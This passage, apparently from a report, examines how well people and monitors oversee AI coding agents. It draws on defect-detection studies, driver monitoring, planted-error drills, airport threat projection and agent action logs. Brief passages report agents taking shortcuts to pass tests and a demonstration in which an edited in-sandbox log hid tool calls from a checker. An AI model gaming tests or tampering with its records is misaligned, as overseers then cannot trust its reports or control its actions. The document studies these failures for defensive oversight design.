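The main experiment had 36 participants aged 19 to 35, mostly intermediate Python programmers. They wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a Garmin watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Each participant completed two rounds of three short tasks. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function straight into the file. Each round included one correct function, one with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and one with a visible defect that failed the checks and came with a comment exposing the problem.

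Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Their work had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed.

In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable outcomes. To find out where the other attempts went wrong, the researchers categorised what participants typed and ran, and traced how far each attempt got.

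| How far the participant got | Round one (36 tasks) | Round two (35 tasks) | Total (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made some further check beyond the automatic ones | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Made a check relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it after these steps | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 (27.8%) | 18 (51.4%) | 28 (39%) |

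Participants made some further check of the agent's code in 37 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, so a monitor that looked only for signs of activity would have passed 86% of the failures. In 23 of those 37 tasks, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, participants tested for a plausible but wrong problem. In another five, they had output in front of them that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it. Participants fixed two defects outside this sequence, and found at least one of them by reading the code directly.

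The billing task shows why activity is not the same as evaluation. The function had to total each member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's version treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. Here are three tests that a participant could run, with made-up amounts:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
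| A charge of 50 and a cancelled charge of 30 | 50 | 50 |
| A charge of 50 and a refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

Only the last test exposes the defect. The test with the cancelled charge is sensible and based on the requirements, but it doesn't reveal the defect. A log would show one run of the program for each test. Only someone who knows which requirement the code breaks could tell the tests apart, and an employer monitoring real work usually doesn't know this.

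Billing was also the easiest of the six, with 9 of 12 participants fixing it. Only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes because the agent had written "less than or equal to" where the task needed "less than". The overall catch rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The share of silent defects fixed also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people used AI agents made no difference.

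Participants improved in the second round mainly because they got better at recognising the defect once they had the evidence. The share of tasks with a further check stayed at about 91%, so more checking does not explain the improvement. Seeing their first results probably helped. One participant concluded that there might be a trap in the questions and checked more thoroughly afterwards. But practice could also have produced some of the gain, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

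### Which signals separated success from failure

Dissanayake and colleagues then compared the signals from tasks where participants fixed the silent defect with the signals from tasks where they did not.

| Signal | Defect fixed | Defect missed | Did it separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes | Yes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% | Yes |
| Self-rated thoroughness, out of 5 | 4.14 | 3.49 | Yes, relative to the person's own baseline |
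| Self-rated confidence, out of 5 | 4.30, then 4.22 | 4.12, then 3.94 | No (figures are for rounds one and two) |
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 | No, the difference reversed within persons |
| Heart and breathing measures | – | – | No reliable difference |

Time on task was the strongest of these signals, but part of the gap arises because people who find a defect then spend time repairing it and testing the repair. Time is also a poor guide across different tasks. Participants spent longer on the timetable function than on the billing one (8.7 minutes against 6.1), but almost all of them missed the timetable function's defect.

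Multiplying the averages suggests that successful participants went roughly seven minutes without typing and unsuccessful ones about two and a half. This contradicts a common assumption in workplace software that an idle keyboard means an idle worker. Dissanayake and colleagues think participants may have used the pauses to read and reason. Participants may also have spent some of that time waiting for the agent to make a repair. The researchers tested 21 keyboard and cursor measures, enough for one to show a difference by chance, but the difference in pauses was large (1.29 standard deviations) and too strong to attribute to chance. Keystroke rate, deletions and cursor movement showed no difference.

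Self-ratings of thoroughness were informative only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was not informative, because one person's usual 5 and another's usual 3 may describe the same amount of checking. However, participants gave their ratings after the task, so catching a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

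Asking participants how confident they were was almost no help in identifying failures. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their first-round results did not make their ratings noticeably more accurate in the second round.

When all 71 tasks were pooled, people who fixed the defect made fewer fixations and fewer, shorter jumps, which looks like calm, close reading. But the 16 people who succeeded once and failed once made about seven more fixations a minute when they succeeded, and the differences in jumps were no longer statistically significant. The pooled pattern therefore probably reflects which people tend to find defects rather than what anyone does when finding one. An alarm based on it would mostly sort staff by their reading habits.

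The heart sensor in the glasses produced data too noisy to use. The watch worked, but neither its heart nor its breathing measures reliably distinguished fixed defects from missed ones, or faulty code from correct code. They mainly showed people relaxing as the session went on. The researchers averaged these signals over whole tasks, which could hide a brief change at the moment someone noticed something. The result is evidence against relying on a consumer watch and task-long averages, but finer measurement might do better.

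A visible failure seemed to sharpen attention briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 5% of the time. Over all the tasks, having already met a visible failure made almost no difference (40% against 39%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the effect suggestive, which seems right, and a larger experiment should come before any attempt to use failures to renew attention.

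The study used short tasks that one participant described as low-stakes, with defects planted in single functions. Gaze or heart measures might do better over a long day of supervising agents, when people get really tired. Nobody has shown this yet for software, but carmakers and regulators have been trying something similar on the road.

### Driver monitoring in cars

Driver monitoring is the most widely deployed way of checking whether people are paying attention to the automation they supervise. This automation is usually partial, meaning that the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes two monitoring methods. A sensor in the steering wheel registers either touch or torque, the small turning force that a hand applies. A camera in the cabin tracks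 the eyes or the position of the head. Both methods infer attention from these signals, and no system on the market can detect what a driver is thinking.

EU rules treat sleepiness and distraction separately. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), cars must detect drowsiness from the driving itself, for example from fewer small steering corrections, more large and sudden ones, and more drifting within the lane. Manufacturers test the system on at least ten people, who normally rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes on a nine-point scale. The main measure is sensitivity:

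sensitivity = drowsy episodes with a warning / all drowsy episodes

A system passes if it detects more than 40% of drowsiness episodes on average, so an approved system may miss more than half of them. The pass criteria set no numerical limit on false alarms. The Commission justifies the low threshold on the grounds that the technology is immature and that drowsiness affects people differently. Here too, detections are checked against self-reports, although people can probably tell that they are sleepy more easily than they can tell that they have overlooked a bug.

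For distraction, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) define a zone where the driver should not be looking. It covers the area more than 30 degrees below eye level, including the driver's lap and the footwell, but excludes the windscreen and a margin around it. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver whose gaze stays in the zone for 3.5 seconds. From 20 km/h up to 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. The system must not identify the driver, and the driver can switch it off. According to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), every new car and van in the EU has needed such a system since 7 July 2026.

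UN Regulation No 171, in the version on EUR-Lex, covers partial driving automation and is the closest counterpart to a rule for overseeing agents. It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. If the driver looks away for five seconds, the car must prompt them to look back, issue a stronger warning within three more seconds, and instruct them to take control within another five. If none of these works, the car brings itself to a safe stop. A glance back at the road can count as renewed attention if it lasts at least 200 milliseconds, but manufacturers must also have a strategy for drivers who keep glancing away.

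In January 2026, a UN working group endorsed hands-off driving on motorways, with a requirement that drivers look ahead as the main safeguard. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that an eye tracker can't detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about something else.

The best evidence on how drivers respond to monitoring comes from Mueller and colleagues, who followed 14 people through their first month with Tesla's Autopilot. The car relied on a torque sensor to detect hands on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none, the car showed a grey icon and a flashing light, then added warning tones, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute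 for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, reports that the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. In around half of these, the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64%. The video showed drivers looking away, taking both hands off the wheel and doing other things more often around the alerts. They had learned how long they could ignore the road and what small movement would silence the reminder. An official who saw only the escalations would have wrongly concluded that the drivers were improving. The study had only 14 drivers, one of whom accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and Autopilot did not use its cabin camera for monitoring at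 the time. Still, the study shows that an alert can be very good at producing the response it measures without getting people to pay attention.

In a second experiment that IIHS describes, 29 people drove a Volvo with partial automation for a month. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more when the system was on than when they drove unassisted, and an update to the attention reminders did not clearly change this. The group that drove after the update was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system.

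Cameras can also miss signs of inattention. The NTSB (2026), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system and listed the limitations of driver monitoring among the safety issues. CNN (2026) reported that the agency found the monitoring had failed to detect glances away from the road, and that neither the drivers nor the automation had braked or steered around the stopped vehicles. According to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*, such systems can't distinguish a driver watching the road from one holding a phone in front of their face. Alcohol also played a part, so better monitoring might not have prevented both crashes.

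IIHS (2024) found little evidence in insurance and crash records that partial automation prevents crashes, but it compared cars with and without automation, not monitored drivers with unmonitored ones, so its results leave open whether monitoring saves lives. BMWs with partial automation did no better than BMWs that only had lane departure prevention, as Automotive Dive reported. Nissans with it crashed less on limited-access roads, but also on slow roads where drivers were unlikely to be using it, which suggests some other cause. The researchers could not tell whether the automation was on at the time of a crash. Much of the monitoring on sale was also weak. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and gave 11 of them the lowest grade, poor.

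### Why a road is easier to monitor than an agent

Gaze tracking is well suited to cars because drivers nearly always need to watch the same place. Danger mostly appears through the windscreen, so a regulator can define inattention with an angle and a number of seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 50 metres in the 3.5 seconds before the warning.

The place where a coding agent's overseer should look changes with every task and depends on the error. It was the handling of refunds in the billing function and a single comparison sign in the timetable function. UN Regulation No 171 requires carmakers to specify the areas relevant to driving, but no software company could draw up such a list for an agent's next thousand actions. To identify the line that needs the overseer's attention, a program would have to do most of the overseer's work itself.

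Sometimes the evidence an overseer needs isn't on the screen. In the online shop example, neither the agent's script nor the request to delete the old table shows that foreign addresses are missing. The developer finds this out only by thinking of an independent check, and a camera would record the same steady gaze whether or not they thought of one. Looking away is also ambiguous. A driver who stares out of the side window for four seconds has stopped supervising the car, but a developer who does the same may be working out what happens to a refund.

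Gaze data can still rule some things out. If a developer's eyes never landed on a 400-line script, they did not read it before approving it. But the review record gives most of the same information without a camera, even where the law allows an employer to use one to draw conclusions about staff.

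## Planted errors as a test of the overseer

An employer can test whether a developer notices bad requests by planting an error, such as a request to run a command that wipes the customer database. The employer knows the developer should reject the request, so approving it is a mistake however long the developer looked at it. Review times and gaze recordings are harder to judge because there is no known right answer to compare them with, and a four-second review may be careful or careless. Hutchison and colleagues' attention checks and the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues gave their programmers were also planted errors, but both studies used exercises rather than people's real work.

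Indirect signals can miss a serious failure. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The system's advice got worse in stages, from 90% correct in the first ten recordings to 0% in the last ten, and participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of the participants also classified each recording before seeing the advice, and those unaided answers did not get reliably worse, so tiredness doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. The average trust rating fell only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03, and just six participants mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse.

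Speed and confidence can also be misleading signs of how well an overseer finds errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for checking an agent's work made people faster at finding errors and more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Employers also can't look up how reliable human overseers generally are, because no general assessment is available, according to *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*.

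### Setting up the test

The employer first needs a set of faults that look like mistakes the agent could make. At the online shop, one might be a request to delete the old table before the row counts match, and another might be a script that skips any address without a postcode. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) built believable grading mistakes with a group that included three educators, then checked them against mistakes ChatGPT-4o made when grading exercises. A language model can also produce faults in bulk. For *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers used one to insert 36 errors into a paper that an agent had written, and gave reviewers an hour to find them. The reviewers knew they were looking for errors, so the exercise tested what they could find rather than what they would notice during ordinary work.

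The set of planted errors should include several kinds, because people may catch one kind and defer on another. Goulas and colleagues showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, when the fair mark was either 8 or 2. Each answer was labelled correct or incorrect, so the fair mark was easy to work out. When the proposed mark was too low, teachers who believed an AI system had proposed it gave marks 22% further from the fair one than teachers who believed a colleague had. When it was too high, the supposed source made no detectable difference. A test with only over-generous marks would have missed the teachers' deference to AI.

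The software then inserts the faults at a known rate but at unpredictable moments, and records how the developer responds. The employer has to decide beforehand what counts as a catch. Rejecting the request clearly counts, but asking the agent whether it is sure perhaps shouldn't, because the agent may say yes and the developer may then approve the request.

Afterwards the software reveals the fault and tells the developer that the request wasn't the agent's. Otherwise they may waste time looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Telling them at once also gives them rare feedback, because most people never find out which of their approvals were mistakes.

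A planted error must be unable to do damage at any point in the test. This is fairly simple with a permission prompt, because the software can display a dangerous command but run a harmless one if the overseer approves it. A defect planted in code is riskier because it could reach customers, so the software has to keep it in a separate copy or block the release until someone removes it.

### Sensitivity and bias

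A developer who rejects every request catches every planted error but gets no work done. The test therefore needs to measure the false-alarm rate, the share of sound requests that the person rejects, as well as the catch rate. According to the entry on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers leave out items with nothing to detect surprisingly often.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that every request gives the reviewer some impression that something is wrong. Faulty requests give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. The formulas, as in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026),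 are:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the catch rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before rejecting anything.

Suppose one reviewer catches 84% of faults and rejects 16% of sound requests, while another catches 98% and rejects 50%. Both have a d' of about 2, so they are about equally good at telling faulty requests from sound ones. On an even mix of items, the first gets 84% of answers right and the second 74%, because they differ in c, which is 0 for the first and about −1 for the second. If a reviewer catches all 20 of 20 faults, d' can't be calculated directly because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction is to count half a miss, which makes H 19.5/20.

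In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose this theory as a general framework for oversight. They argue that overseers can't reduce risk unless they reliably detect errors, and that features of the task, the system and the person may affect sensitivity and bias. They extend the idea to unfair outputs, where the employer must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs count as errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the two measures to language models acting as overseers, to distinguish whether an elaborate account of the work fools them (lower d') or makes them more suspicious (lower c).

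### A dangerous command for 1,053 testers

Before making an automated check the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

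The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check, which screens each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

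| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers did worse on the commands the check missed, blocking 5% of them compared with 15% of the rest. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, pointed out that the check would still have let 11% through.

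The test environment could have raised or lowered the 13.6%. Testers had none of their own code at stake, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer working on a live database. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. The decline over the session is harder to interpret. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different testers, and those who had got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

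Anthropic's interest in replacing most prompts is a reason for caution here too. Anthropic published no false-alarm rates for this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, the vendor recorded the testers' answers, and a slightly favourable choice of commands could hardly produce a gap of 75 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that people working through a stream of prompts miss most dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence of how many a particular company's developers would miss.

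A rough calculation shows what the missing false-alarm rate would add. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests in ordinary use. Suppose that all of those requests were safe, and that the testers would have rejected safe requests at the same rate. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different groups of people:

d' = z(0.136) − z(0.03) ≈ −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8

c = −½ (−1.10 − 1.88) ≈ 1.5

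The first row of the next table is this illustration, and the other two are hypothetical reviewers for comparison.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, with the users' 3% | 13.6% | 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Same sensitivity, neutral threshold | 66% | 34% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Much better sensitivity | 89% | 3% | 3.1 | 0.3 |

On these figures, if people were told to be more suspicious and adopted a neutral threshold, they would catch two-thirds of the dangerous commands but also reject a third of the safe ones. To catch 89% without more false alarms, they would have to get far better at telling the two apart.

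The drop from 17% to 5% could also have more than one cause. If false alarms stayed at 3%, sensitivity (d') fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, which would suggest that people had stopped reading. If false alarms also fell, to about 0.5%, d' stayed at 0.9 and people had only become more reluctant to reject. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, found the second pattern among airport screeners, whose thresholds shifted in longer sessions while their sensitivity did not fall.

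Buser's thesis also gives a reason to distrust the 0.8. The formula for d' assumes that faulty and sound items vary equally in how suspicious they look. In X-ray images, the bags with threats vary more, and researchers use another measure:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the sound items divided by the spread of the faulty ones, about 0.6 for X-ray images. With the same two rates, d_a is about 0.04, which would mean the testers could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Nobody knows the right value of s for permission prompts. An employer could estimate it by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision, but a single pair of very low rates isn't enough to determine how sensitive a reviewer is.

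### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have much more experience with planted errors. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it was a projection. If so, the screener inspects the bag again with the projection removed. Like people who approve an agent's actions, screeners make a long series of quick decisions and almost never meet a real threat.

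In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) asked how many projections it takes to get a dependable score for one screener. They analysed 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added a threat image to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that their detection was being monitored.

The researchers estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. They split each screener's results into two halves, calculated the catch rate in each, and checked how closely the two rates agreed across screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times with new random splits. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average catch rate stayed below 90%.

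As the average catch rate rose, the test became worse at distinguishing between screeners. A reliability of 0.7 needed 93 projections in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Most scores were by then close to the maximum, which left little room for real differences between screeners to show. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year. The data don't show which, and an employer who reuses the same planted errors would face the same problem.

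A score can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, such as a knack for spotting fake pictures. Buser and colleagues therefore compared screeners' projection scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these on average. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score, the odds of catching the item were about 1.46 times as high (the paper's text gives 1.48). If a screener with an average score catches 79% of items, one scoring a standard deviation higher would catch about 85%, and one scoring a standard deviation lower would catch about 72%.

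This effect is real but modest, and it came from scores based on an average of 1,072 projections per screener. A score based on 100 would be more affected by chance and should predict less well. Screeners also caught a larger share of projections than of real items, so a 90% score doesn't mean that a screener would stop 90% of real threats. An earlier study cited by Buser and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between projection scores and covert tests in one dataset and no correlation in another.

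The airport data also lack a usable false-alarm rate. Screeners pull aside many bags for good reasons other than a weapon, such as a large bottle of liquid, and the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags. Permission prompts have the same problem, because a developer may reject a safe command to do the job another way. Some airport systems show whole prepared images, including ones known to be harmless, so false alarms can be counted. An employer could likewise mix in prepared requests known to be sound.

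### How many planted errors it takes

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows as a test gets longer, and it fitted the airport data well. If a test has reliability r₁, then a test k times as long has reliability

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Solving for k shows how much longer the test must be to reach a given reliability:

k = r₂ × (1 − r₁) / (r₁ × (1 − r₂))

Suppose an overseer reviews 50 of an agent's actions a day and 2.9% of them are planted errors, or 1.45 a day. If 100 planted errors give a reliability of 0.7, as at the airport, the test would reach that reliability after 69 working days. A reliability of 0.8 would require (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.71, times as many planted errors, which is 171.

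| Reliability | Planted errors needed | Working days | Working days, using the airport's four-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 69 | 86 |
| 0.8 | 171 | 118 | 148 |
| 0.9 | 386 | 266 | 332 |

The times in the last column are longer because they include the later years, when the test had become too easy. The airport figures may not apply to software at all, since reliability depends on how much people's catch rates differ. If overseers' true catch rates averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, reaching a reliability of 0.7 would take about 58 planted errors, or 40 working days. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would take 233 planted errors, or 161 working days.

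Buser and colleagues report that a reliability of 0.7 is acceptable for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, its reliability should be at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Even in the optimistic version, reaching 0.8 takes roughly six months of data and reaching 0.9 takes more than a year, by which time the agent, the project and the person's habits may all have changed. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners whose scores fall too low, yet in the last half-year of the study 82% of screeners had seen too few projections for a reliability of 0.8, and none had seen enough for 0.9.

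The score also can't show that an overseer is tired on a particular afternoon, because an overseer with 50 actions a day would see no planted errors on about 23% of days, and a single miss on any other day could be bad luck. A miss is still worth showing to the overseer, who can learn from it without being graded on it.

Teams are much easier to judge than individual overseers. Ten overseers would produce 100 results in about seven working days. If their long-run catch rate for planted errors were 80%, the rate in a sample of that size would usually fall between 72% and 88%. An employer could find out in about two weeks whether a new layout for permission prompts had cut the team's catch rate from 80% to 60%. The employer wouldn't need to know which overseers missed which errors.

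### The dispute over reliance drills

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) want organisations to make planted errors a standard part of managing AI risk. In a reliance drill, someone secretly makes an AI system's output worse and checks whether the user follows it. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the user would have solved better alone, so a planted error is a fair test only if the user could have caught it. An expert can plant the error by editing the output by hand, or someone can instruct the model to mislead. When instructed this way, GPT-4o mini confidently gave a wrong answer to a question about heart sounds that it normally answered correctly.

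The main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients. In perhaps one email in a thousand, the AI inserts a small but important medical mistake. If the doctor tries to send that email, the email system blocks it and shows a warning. Repeated failures could lead to a training course. The closest precedent is simulated phishing, in which companies send their own staff fake scam emails.

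At a rate of one in a thousand, the drill could remind doctors to read, but it could hardly measure how carefully each one reads. A doctor who sends 50 such emails a day would see one drill a month and would need 2,000 working days to see 100. A rate high enough to measure individual doctors would mean many more interruptions and much more deception.

People have good reason to be troubled by the deception. Hunter and colleagues accept that staff may become anxious if they feel they could be tricked at any moment, and recommend that employers monitor morale and explain the purpose of the drills afterwards. Employers can go further by announcing in advance that drills will happen without saying when, as happens with airport projection. This removes the worst of the deception but probably doesn't remove the anxiety.

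Drills also take time. If each revealed prompt takes two minutes, 1.45 a day comes to about three minutes, which is tolerable. But a defect hidden in a long script could take an hour to debug, and a delay during an emergency could do real harm. Hunter and colleagues suggest scheduling drills to avoid emergencies or letting doctors suspend the drills. In some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. This is safer but less realistic, since people may behave differently when they know that nothing is at stake.

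Bainbridge's warning that operators would stop trusting a system with artificial failures applies here too. People might reject good advice or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues again rely on debriefing, but an employer can also measure the false-alarm rate to check whether people are rejecting good advice. If false alarms rise along with the catch rate, the drills may have made people more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors.

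Planted errors may also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of projected images and judged that 34% had a visual flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where it would be easy to detect. Screeners might then learn to spot flawed images instead of threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose because the other two-thirds looked realistic, and the covert tests support this argument. For coding agents, the best source of realistic faults is probably the agent's own past mistakes, presented in its usual style.

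The hardest objection to answer is that planting errors makes errors more common, and people are more likely to detect common targets than rare ones. If one request in a thousand is really dangerous and the employer adds planted errors at 2.9%, bad requests become about 30 times as common, and people may catch a larger share of them than they otherwise would. Beliefs about the error rate may also matter. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), language models that were told 3% of the items they reviewed were wrong, when the true figure was 30%, made 7.2 fewer checks per draft, though this result is not direct evidence about people.

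Airports treat this effect as a benefit, because they project fake threats to keep screeners alert to real ones. That benefit lasts only while the planting continues. An employer who runs drills for one month a year will probably measure a better catch rate than the team achieves in the other eleven. Feedback on the tests can also mislead people. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no projection. Similarly, a developer who rejects a deletion and learns that it wasn't a test might take that as permission to go ahead. Airports guard against this mistake with covert tests that use real objects.

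Hunter and colleagues did not test the drills they proposed, but they outlined a trial. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour, working alone, with ordinary AI help, or with AI help that included one or two drills and feedback on them. If the drilled group did worse overall than the group with ordinary AI help, the drills might have taught its members to reject good advice. A one-hour session could not show whether the effect lasts or how people would feel about drills after a year.

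## Monitoring what the agent does and reports

Planted errors, timing and gaze data show how the overseer behaves. An employer also needs to know what the agent did, because a careless approval does no harm if an automated check stops the command, and because overseers mostly judge an agent's work by the agent's own reports.

The basic record is the action log. An agent reads files, edits them and runs commands by sending requests, called tool calls, to the software around it. That software carries out each call and can store its exact text, time and result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions, which typically contained 59 actions each. Only 0.3% of the 355,942 tool calls matched patterns for irreversible commands, so someone reading every entry would see about 300 others for each match.

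The log is useful because the agent doesn't write it, but the agent must also be unable to edit it. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) kept a signed record of every tool call outside the agent's sandbox. In a scripted demonstration, one change to the copy inside the sandbox hid two calls from a checker that read that copy, but the signed record still had them. A real model never altered its copy in 40 runs, so this precaution takes little effort but guards against something that seems to be rare.

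Many employers don't have a good log of what their agents do. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that the software frameworks for building agents don't consistently generate the records needed for monitoring. In July, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) wrote in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that no mature infrastructure yet exists for monitoring the number of agents that companies are deploying.

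### Rules, sequences and classifiers

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a person. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes, whether its actions can be reversed, and what it is able to do, such as choosing its own tools. Deleting a table of customers' addresses, for example, is high-stakes and hard to reverse. The report recommends several layers of checks because no single check catches everything, and warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. It proposes a framework and has no experimental evidence on error rates.

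The simplest layer is a fixed rule, such as blocking any command that contains the words "drop table". Rules are fast and predictable, but they miss a deletion inside a script and flag harmless text. One of Ghosh's early rules flagged a variable named "nc" because a networking program has the same name. In Ghosh's main experiment, where coding agents sometimes took shortcuts to pass a test, the rules caught 27 of 55 shortcuts and a language model reading the record caught all 55. Each method also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs.

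Rules do much better when software can compute the right answer. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used the data returned by agents' tools to recalculate the totals the agents reported. This caught 60% of failed runs, or 96% when combined with a check that the agent had made every required call, and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs.

Dubey also tested a way of detecting unusual sequences. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step, then scores how surprising each real step is. Because an agent can go wrong gradually, the monitor adds up the surprise:

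S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the surprise at step t in standard deviations, and κ is an allowance for normal variation. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when the running total exceeds 4. A single step with a surprise of 1.2 is unremarkable, but each one adds 0.7 to the total, so the sixth in a row triggers the alarm.

The monitor works for agents that get stuck in a loop, and it detected 48% to 100% of these loops depending on the dataset. It is poorly suited to catching a single destructive command. On an outside benchmark, it caught 51% of failures with at least nine steps left to run and none with three or fewer. It also needs recalibrating for each model. After learning from one model's runs, it raised false alarms on 75% of another model's healthy runs.

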